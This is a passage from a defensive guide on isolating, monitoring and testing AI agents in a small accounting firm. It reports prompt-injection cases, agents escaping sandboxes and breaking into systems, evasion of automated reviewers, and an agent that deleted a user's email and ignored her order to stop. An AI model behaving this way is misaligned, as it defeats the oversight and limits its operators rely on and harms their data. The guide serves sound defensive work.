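The agents in these tests used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the number that worked fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks, which describes IronClaw better than OpenClaw. However, the researchers had a limited budget and did little to adapt the attacks that failed, whereas a real attacker would adapt them.

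### A separate account or computer

The simplest barrier is an operating-system account that only the agent uses. Windows or macOS then keeps the agent out of the bookkeeper's Documents folder and saved passwords, whatever the model outputs. But both accounts share a kernel, and a flaw in it could let an attacker get from the agent's account into the bookkeeper's.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials, and not running it on an ordinary work or home computer. It recommends that anyone who wants to try OpenClaw use a virtual machine or a separate device that nobody uses for daily work, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data. Microsoft adds that most organisations may do best not to install it.

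The accounting firm can meet all of these conditions except the last, because invoices are confidential. A separate computer protects everything the agent doesn't need, but the agent has to be able to read the invoices.

### A sandbox around files and programs

An agent may run a program that starts others. Software that checks the agent's tool calls inspects only the first program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends operating-system limits, which apply to every program in the sandbox however it started.

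The company's red team considers three limits mandatory:

- The agent can connect only to approved places on the network.
- It can't write outside its working folder.
- It can't write to its own settings, wherever they are.

The team recommends, but does not require, a ban on agents reading other files. The guidance is for programmers, whose agents often need to read settings elsewhere on the machine. In an accounting firm, most of the harm would come from an agent reading files, so the firm should treat this ban as mandatory too.

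In Pirch and colleagues' tests, only two attacks got past a sandbox meant to stop them, both because of small mistakes. IronClaw let an attacker change its settings, and NemoClaw revealed its built-in instructions.

A sandbox around a whole agent does not protect the things inside it from each other. NemoClaw kept attackers away from the host computer's files, but all five attacks on the separation of users, skills and memory succeeded, because these shared one sandbox. If the firm's agent keeps the bakery's and the landlord's papers in one sandbox, an attacker who takes over the agent during a job for the bakery can also read the landlord's papers. A fresh sandbox for each job would prevent this.

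Vendors also move parts of an agent out of the sandbox for practical reasons. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. At first, Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop out and left inside only the code that Claude writes and runs. It also moved out the MCP tools installed on the computer, some of which need to work with other local programs. Anthropic considers the security loss from moving the loop minimal, and leaves it to administrators to decide which local tools to allow. Those tools therefore need the same scrutiny as any other program on the PC.

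Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The accounting firm could share its supplier lists as read-only and give the agent a writable folder for new invoices.

### A list of permitted network destinations

Limits on an agent's file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent without network limits can send out any secret it can read, and that without file limits it can easily escape its sandbox and get onto the network.

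In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud login keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. The defences Anthropic built into the model are designed to catch actions that conflict with the user's wishes, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outgoing connection, or access to the file with the keys, would have prevented this.

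The usual method is to block every connection except those on a short list. The accounting firm's agent needs to reach four destinations: the mail system, the file store, the ledger and the company that supplies the model. A flaw in Cowork showed that what the agent can do at each destination should also be limited.

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its list of approved addresses. An outside researcher found that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter allowed the connection because the address was on the list. Anthropic now checks that such requests carry the credential issued to the virtual machine sending them. It also recommends treating each approved address as permission to use every function available there. For the accounting firm, permission to contact the file store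 would include any feature for sharing files with outsiders, unless somebody turns that feature off.

A taken-over agent can also leak data through its ordinary replies. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests by the same red team, mostly on agents that people use through a chat. Strict network limits slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. But the agent still often gave them passwords and keys in the chat. The accounting firm's agent could similarly leak data in a reply to a supplier. The firm's policy already has the agent save replies as drafts without attachments, so a bookkeeper can see the text before it is sent.

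### Credentials the agent can't reach

The testers could obtain those secrets because the agents could read them. Many programmers store keys in environment variables, which is reasonable when only their own code runs there. An agent that can run commands can read those variables. NVIDIA advises keeping long-lived secrets in a separate store and giving the agent at most a short-lived token with narrow permissions, which the owner revokes when the task ends.

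Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two ways to keep an access token away from the code an agent runs. One is to build the token into a connection when the sandbox starts, so the agent can use the connection without seeing the token. The other is to keep the token in a vault outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which fetches the token and contacts the service for the agent.

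Anthropic prefers using a proxy to relying on narrow tokens alone, because a narrow token is safe only if its owner has correctly guessed what a clever model could do with it. A taken-over agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy, but only while it is running and only if the proxy allows them.

### Settings, memory and add-ons

How long a takeover lasts depends on what the attacker can rewrite. Suppose an attacker uses a malicious email to take over the firm's agent for one job. Under the firm's policy, the attacker can then post one false entry. If the attacker can also change the agent's memory or instructions, the takeover can continue into later jobs. At 45 invoices a day, the attacker could post 900 false entries in 20 working days.

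Settings can be dangerous even before the agent does any work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, the program read the folder's settings as it started, and those settings could contain commands from whoever made the folder. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the user's answer.

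Some of the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings are hard to protect because the agent has good reasons to change them. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well operating-system defences protect these files once an attacker controls the agent. They ran a simple Linux agent modelled on OpenClaw and gave it tasks in coding, research, system administration and general assistance.

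The first experiment tested five ways of locking the memory file against six types of change. Ordinary file permissions stopped three or four of the six, depending on who owned the file. Three stronger locks stopped all six, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The operating system cannot distinguish an approved update from an unapproved one when the same account makes the same change to the same file.

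The researchers then tested whether software could detect the attacks, using 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs. Not every method could classify all of these cases.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE: compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco: applies fixed rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE: looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
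| UNICORN: maps which programs and files affected each other | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistics on the size and timing of changes, by type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree trained on earlier attacks | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

At these rates, 50 jobs a day would produce about 48 false alarms from STIDE and 18 from Falco. The decision tree would produce two or three, but it detected only 15 of the 55 attacks and could not judge 32 others. Logs reliably recorded which program had changed each file, whether the change was legitimate or part of an attack.

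AIDE raises false alarms because it detects change, whether or not the change is legitimate. Of the 60 ordinary runs, 32 included a legitimate change to the agent's memory, instructions or settings. AIDE raised an alarm in all 32 and in none of the other 28. This matters a great deal to the accounting firm, because AIDE is poorly suited to an agent that is supposed to learn as it works.

The policy forbids the firm's invoice agent to write to its long-term memory, so the firm can use one of the strong locks without losing anything and treat any change as an alarm. There were no false alarms in 28 runs, but that is too few runs to establish that they would be rare, since a true rate of 10% could give the same result. Even so, the firm is in a much better position than someone whose agent keeps notes. The office manager would edit the instructions by hand, which is the only way of changing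 such files that NVIDIA's guidance accepts.

For agents that do need to update themselves, Chen and colleagues suggest making each update a separate step, for example through a trusted program that decides whether to make the change. They did not build or test such a program.

In the study, the researchers used backups that the agent's account couldn't reach to restore its files after all eight attacks they tried. Backups kept under the agent's own account were useless if the attacker destroyed them along with the files. Restoring a backup removes any legitimate changes made since it was taken, and somebody has to know which backup is older than the attack.

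Add-ons need the same locks as settings, because an attacker who can't change the agent's instructions could change a skill instead.

### Where the comparison with operating systems breaks down

Some of the weaknesses that Pirch and colleagues describe have familiar remedies. Operating systems have kept users apart for decades, so programmers know how to stop one user from reading another's conversations. The researchers think that combining the protections already found among the four agents would improve security without new research.

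Pirch and colleagues call some other abilities of agents "insecure by design". They don't list these abilities, but the clearest example is reading outside material, because a model can't reliably separate instructions from data. A processor can, by refusing to run anything in memory marked as data. In the four agents, the results of one tool also remain in the model's context when it decides how to use the next, whereas an operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call only the text it needs and labelling text by its source, as information flow control does.

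*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies a further difference, which it calls a semantic gap. The firm's rule might be "don't tell suppliers about a client's finances", but the operating system handles files and network addresses and has no way to check whether a sentence in an email breaks that rule. Ordinary software has layers between such rules and the operating system. A browser, for instance, tracks which website a piece of data belongs to and can apply rules that the kernel couldn't. Agents turn a general request directly into low-level actions, which leaves few places to put a check. A second model could fill the gap by judging each action, but its judgement would be unpredictable and an attacker could try to deceive it as well.

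A more basic objection is that a capable model will find a way out of any container. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service to get around their isolation, and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes such failures to gaps in the barriers, which it argues engineers can find and close because the rules are explicit. Adding a restriction also leaves the earlier ones in force, whereas retraining a model can make it worse in some respects.

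This is a good reason to keep building barriers, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one without gaps. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held and the parts that failed were ones the company had written itself, which suggests looking for gaps in custom-built parts. A small firm should avoid home-made barriers and look for anything its separate systems share. A network folder that both the agent's computer and the bookkeeper's PC can write to is a possible route from one to the other.

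### A container, a virtual machine or a spare computer

The accounting firm has three practical places to put its agent. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network but uses the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A spare computer shares nothing with the office PCs except the network.

| | Container | Virtual machine | Spare computer |
|---|---|---|---|
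| Protection of the office PC | Weakest, because a flaw in the shared kernel can let an attacker out | Strong, as escapes are rare | Strong, if the network keeps the two apart |
| Cost | No new hardware | No new hardware if a PC has memory to spare | A basic PC and its upkeep |
| Effort to set up | Needs someone who understands container settings | Needs some expertise, mainly to limit what it shares with the PC | Little beyond setting up any PC, plus network limits |
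| Effort to start afresh | Very little | Little, by returning to a saved clean copy | More, because someone has to wipe and reinstall it |

TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* ranks them differently, rating containers and virtual machines "high" for isolation and a spare computer only "medium". Its reason is that a spare computer is a real machine with real credentials. But the owner can choose which credentials to put on it, and a virtual machine holding the same passwords would expose the same accounts. Microsoft says a container often needs further hardening, or a stronger sandbox, if hostile code may run in it. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation, and finds that the delay it adds is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

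For a firm without technical staff, the spare computer is the best choice. An office manager can see what is on it and unplug it if something goes wrong, while a wrongly shared folder in a virtual machine is easy to miss. If an outside IT company looks after the firm's PCs, a virtual machine may be better, because returning to a clean copy takes minutes. The firm's antivirus software would need attention, though, because companies that tried Cowork found that the security software on their PCs couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

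The firm could also rent a disposable PC in Microsoft's data centres to run the agent, using Windows 365 for Agents. The service is meant for organisations that manage their machines centrally, so it would probably suit the IT company better than the office manager.

Whichever it chooses, the firm should rebuild it regularly. If the agent keeps a copy of every invoice it opens, it will have 12,500 after 250 working days, and a single successful attack could expose them all. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding virtual machines weekly, which would limit the number of copies to 250. The firm should keep a clean copy of the agent's instructions and settings, without passwords, somewhere the agent can't reach. If it rebuilds because of a suspected attack, it should also issue new credentials.

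The network limits should be on the office router or another device that the agent can't change. The firm may need to pay someone to set them up, but this is worth more than stronger isolation for the agent. A spare computer with open internet access and the bookkeeper's password would protect the 1,200 working copies on the bookkeeper's PC, but leave all 12,000 files in the file store exposed.

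## Approving, recording, testing and recovering

Under the accounting firm's policy, the agent stops at anything unusual and leaves it to the bookkeeper. The firm's protection therefore depends partly on how well a busy bookkeeper judges a request. The firm also needs to find out what its agent did, check that the agent's limits work, and repair the damage when they fail.

### Which actions need a person's consent

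Human approval is most useful where a mistake would be damaging or hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has software first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones without asking, and send only the rest to a person.

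At the firm, the agent can save an invoice in the bakery's folder without asking, because anyone can move the invoice later. The rules forbid the agent to open payroll records. A person must approve any change to a supplier's bank details, because such a change could send money to a thief.

Suppose the firm instead asked the bookkeeper to approve every tool call. If the average job has six calls, 50 jobs produce 300 prompts a day, which take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. Suppose the firm later lets the agent pay bills and send email, but asks for approval only for payments and new recipients. If there are 12 of these a day, the prompts take 4 minutes. Even if the bookkeeper spent a minute on each, they would take only 12 minutes.

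### Why frequent prompts stop working

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and during each session the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts. A bookkeeper with 300 prompts spread over an eight-hour day would reach the fiftieth after 80 minutes. The testers knew they weren't working on real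 projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust. A vendor may therefore be wrong to relax its checks because a user keeps clicking "approve".

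Approval prompts have problems besides fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those that went beyond it. Many of these probably seemed helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But about a third let the assistant read their private messages.

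Another group in the same study first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When later asked about actions outside the task, they approved 67% of them. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison between groups isn't fully randomized. Even so, an office that sets every rule to "ask" postpones its decisions until it is busiest.

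### What the prompt should show

A request can look harmless because the harm happened several steps earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, and the file's name doesn't show that it contains the full records.

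The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
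| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had fuller information. Even with the best format, they approved about one in four. They also had more reason to be suspicious than a bookkeeper who sees one fraudulent request in a month. This may partly explain why they refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14%.

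People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects in its work. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. Warnings helped when they interrupted the work and were easy to check.

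For a change of bank details, the firm's prompt should show the old and new account numbers, the message containing the new one, and a warning that a payment may be impossible to recover. The ledger program should write this text, because an attacker who controls the agent could have it describe the change as routine. The approval should cover only the values on the screen, so that the agent can't alter them afterwards. The firm can easily check the change by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, never one from the email.

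### Automated reviewers

A second model can approve or refuse actions in place of a person. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default in Claude Code for several paid plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps too. An office may therefore get an automated reviewer without having chosen one.

Anthropic shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool results, because planted instructions arrive through them. The company's probes check those results separately.

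*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. It approved 99.1% of them in the company's own use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's reviewer on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised.

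| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Claude Code: deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| Codex: invented cases of an agent overstepping (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Codex: invented cases of planted instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.7% |

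Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from just 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ambiguous tasks test this weakness, which probably explains much of the 81%. The same mistake could happen at the accounting firm, because if the bookkeeper's standing instructions tell the agent to keep supplier records up to date, a false account number looks like an authorised update.

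Anthropic's comparison with people is still a strong argument for automated review of routine work. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it had missed. Anthropic designed the test and sells the product, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to that alone. The comparison is little help in judging a bookkeeper who phones the supplier, because neither the testers nor the reviewer checked facts outside the computer. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own reviewer is no guarantee, because testers misled it.

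When a reviewer passes hard decisions to a person, that person can still get them wrong. In another part of Yan's study, a model correctly referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

Most reviewers read a command without seeing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a reviewer that first runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection. Caper reports the effects to a reviewing model, then keeps or discards the result. In 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a program the agent had to run, damage occurred in 7.8% with Caper and 62.7% with Claude Code's reviewer. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless.

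Caper works on programmers' commands, but an office can get some of the same benefit from a ledger program that previews changes before saving them. For the accounting firm, an automated reviewer is a useful extra check on routine actions, but it shouldn't replace the phone call.

### What a log has to hold

If a supplier's account number turns out to be false, the firm will want to know who changed it and why. It can find out who changed it if the agent has its own identity and the log records both the agent and the person it acted for. To find out why, the firm needs a log that links the change to what the agent had read.

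| Part of the record | Example for a change of bank details |
|---|---|
| Actor | The invoice agent, acting for the bookkeeper |
| Start of the job | The supplier's email, with its identifier and time of arrival |
| Material read before the action | The email, its attachment and the supplier list, with a copy or fingerprint of each |
| Exact action | The tool, the old account number and the new one |
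| Result | The ledger refused the change and referred it to the bookkeeper |
| Approval | Who gave it, when, and what the screen showed |
| Versions | The model, instructions and add-ons in use |

(A fingerprint here is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.)

The record should come from the software that carries out the actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built such a recorder. It also tracks ancestry, so when the agent makes a new file from three others, the new file's record lists all three. Software that used these records flagged 89.2% of 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. When the researchers let it block actions, harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of cases for one agent.

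Such a record shows the order of events but can't prove what caused them. If the agent read four documents before it asked for the change, the investigator has to examine all four and judge which one led to the request.

The agent must not be able to alter the log, because an attacker who controls the agent could then alter it too. Li and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes a mail agent steal data and then delete the evidence. The six agencies recommend keeping agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The firm can have the software around the model send each log entry to a separate account that accepts new entries but refuses changes. The mail system, file store and ledger also keep their own records. If the ledger shows 46 entries from the agent on a day when the agent's log shows 45, someone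 should investigate the difference.

A supplier may wait two months before asking about a missing payment, so a log kept for 30 days would be gone by then. Keeping logs for a year would be safer. The logs contain client information, so only a few people should be able to read them.

TechInformed reports that in June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook to help firms use logs to reconstruct what happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft (2026) followed it with guidance on attacks through MCP tools. The firm's IT company should check in advance that the necessary logs are switched on, because they can't be created afterwards.

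### A test plan without specialists

The firm can usefully test a copy of its agent with the same model and settings but with invented clients, a test mailbox and no real contacts.

| What to test | How to test it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Send 50 invented invoices, some for clients with similar names | Every invoice is in the right place with the right amount |
| Limits | Use the agent's account, without the model, to try each forbidden action | The mail system, file store or ledger refuses every one |
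| Planted instructions | Include requests for something harmless and visible, such as an agreed code word in a draft | The code word never appears |
| Approval | Put an invented change of bank details among ordinary requests | The bookkeeper phones the supplier |
| Stopping | Disable the agent's account during a job | The agent's next action fails |
| Recovery | Restore a test client's folder from a backup | The folder is complete, and the work takes no longer than the firm can wait |

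The firm should tell staff that it runs approval drills, but not when. Practice seems to help. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the participants who recognised the risk said the experience had made them more cautious, although their behaviour may not match what they said.

Testing the limits set on an agent takes few repetitions. If the file store blocks the agent's account from opening payroll records, it will keep doing so unless someone changes a setting. Testing the model takes many more attempts, because it may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth.

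Suppose the firm runs 300 independent tests and the code word never appears. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The firm can say with 95% confidence only that the rate for tests like these is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Thirty clean tests cannot rule out a rate of nearly 10%, and the firm would need about 3,000 clean tests to support its earlier guess of 0.1%.

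As with Anthropic's browser tests, repeating a scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one, so sending 30 invoices ten times each isn't 300 independent tests. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. Counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%.

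A fixed set of tests also understates the danger from an attacker who adapts, as the published results for coding agents showed. The safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past its reviewer, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them. Apollo then repeated its tests with attacks it had kept back, and the reviewer still missed about half of those it had missed before. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Caper against an attacker who studies it and tries to get around it.

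Researchers have published larger test suites. AgentDojo's office and banking tasks are the closest to the firm's work, and InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench also test agents against planted instructions. SABER, from which Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks, is for coding agents. Running any of these suites requires a programmer, so the firm should ask its vendor for results from the version and settings the firm will use. Good results on a public suite are weaker evidence if the maker has tuned its product to those tests.

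The firm's own tests are best for finding faults and comparing one version with the next. If the code word appears even once, outside text can steer the agent, and the firm has to rely on the limits it has placed on the agent. The firm should repeat the tests after every change of model, tool or setting.

### The order of recovery

1. Stop the agent from outside the chat. Yan recounts how an agent began deleting a safety researcher's email, despite an instruction to confirm first, and carried on when she told it to stop. Disabling its account or unplugging its network cable doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The computer should stay on, since switching it off can destroy evidence.
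2. Revoke its credentials. A thief who has copied a key can go on using it after the agent has stopped.
3. Preserve the logs, before anyone repairs or rebuilds anything.
4. Inspect the agent's memory, instructions and add-ons. A planted note that survives can repeat the damage when the agent restarts.
5. Reverse the changes, using the logs and backups. A person should direct this. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows an agent its own changes and lets it undo them. In 36 of 102 dangerous tasks the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.
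6. Notify the people affected, along with any authority the law requires.

If money may have left an account, someone should phone the bank at once, while a colleague starts on the first step.

Some actions can't be undone. A firm can't make a payroll file secret again after a stranger has read it, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment after the thief has withdrawn it. Deleted files may be lost permanently if there is no backup. A firm can replace a leaked password so that the stolen copy stops working, but the bakery's staff can't replace their salaries and home addresses. Approval is therefore most valuable before data or money leaves the firm, while backups can undo many mistakes inside it.

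### A false change of bank details

Suppose a criminal breaks into the flour supplier's email account and sends the accounting firm an invoice, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent posts the invoice as unpaid. It can't change bank details, so it refers the new account number to the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper phones the supplier to check, the fraud fails and the supplier learns that someone has broken into its email.

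But the request arrives at the end of a long day, and the bookkeeper approves it without phoning. The bakery pays the supplier $1,200 every Friday. Three payments go to the criminal before the supplier calls on the fourth Monday to ask where its money is.

The bookkeeper phones the bakery and its bank, because the latest payment is only three days old and the bank may be able to recall it. Meanwhile the office manager disables the agent's account, unplugs its network cable and revokes its credentials. Nobody knows yet whether the agent is at fault. Stopping it means entering 50 invoices a day by hand, which takes 200 minutes at four minutes each.

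The manager then copies the original email, the agent's log, the approval record and the ledger's history to a place that neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can change. This also protects the bookkeeper from suspicion of tampering with the evidence. The log shows that the agent stayed within its limits. It read the email and requested the change, and the ledger rejected it. The failure was in the approval, which the bookkeeper gave nine seconds after opening the prompt.

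Next the manager compares the agent's memory, instructions and invoice skill with the clean copies and finds no differences. The criminal may have written to the firm about other clients, so the manager also lists every change of bank details in the past three months. There are eight, and a colleague phones each supplier to confirm the change.

To reverse the change, the firm takes the old account number from the log and confirms it with the supplier by phone. The bookkeeper corrects the affected entries one by one and leaves the false ones visible in the history. Restoring the whole ledger from a backup made before the fraud would also remove about 750 genuine invoices from the past 15 working days.

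The bakery and the supplier already know about the incident. The firm also tells its insurer and the police, and asks a lawyer whether it has to tell a regulator. That depends on the country and on whether personal data leaked. Deadlines can be short, so a firm should look up the rules before an incident happens.

Before restarting the agent with new credentials, the firm changes the ledger so that new bank details take effect only after a second employee has recorded the time of the phone call and the name of the person who answered. The firm also adds the false invoice to its tests. The bank recovers the third payment, but the criminal has already withdrawn the other $2,400.
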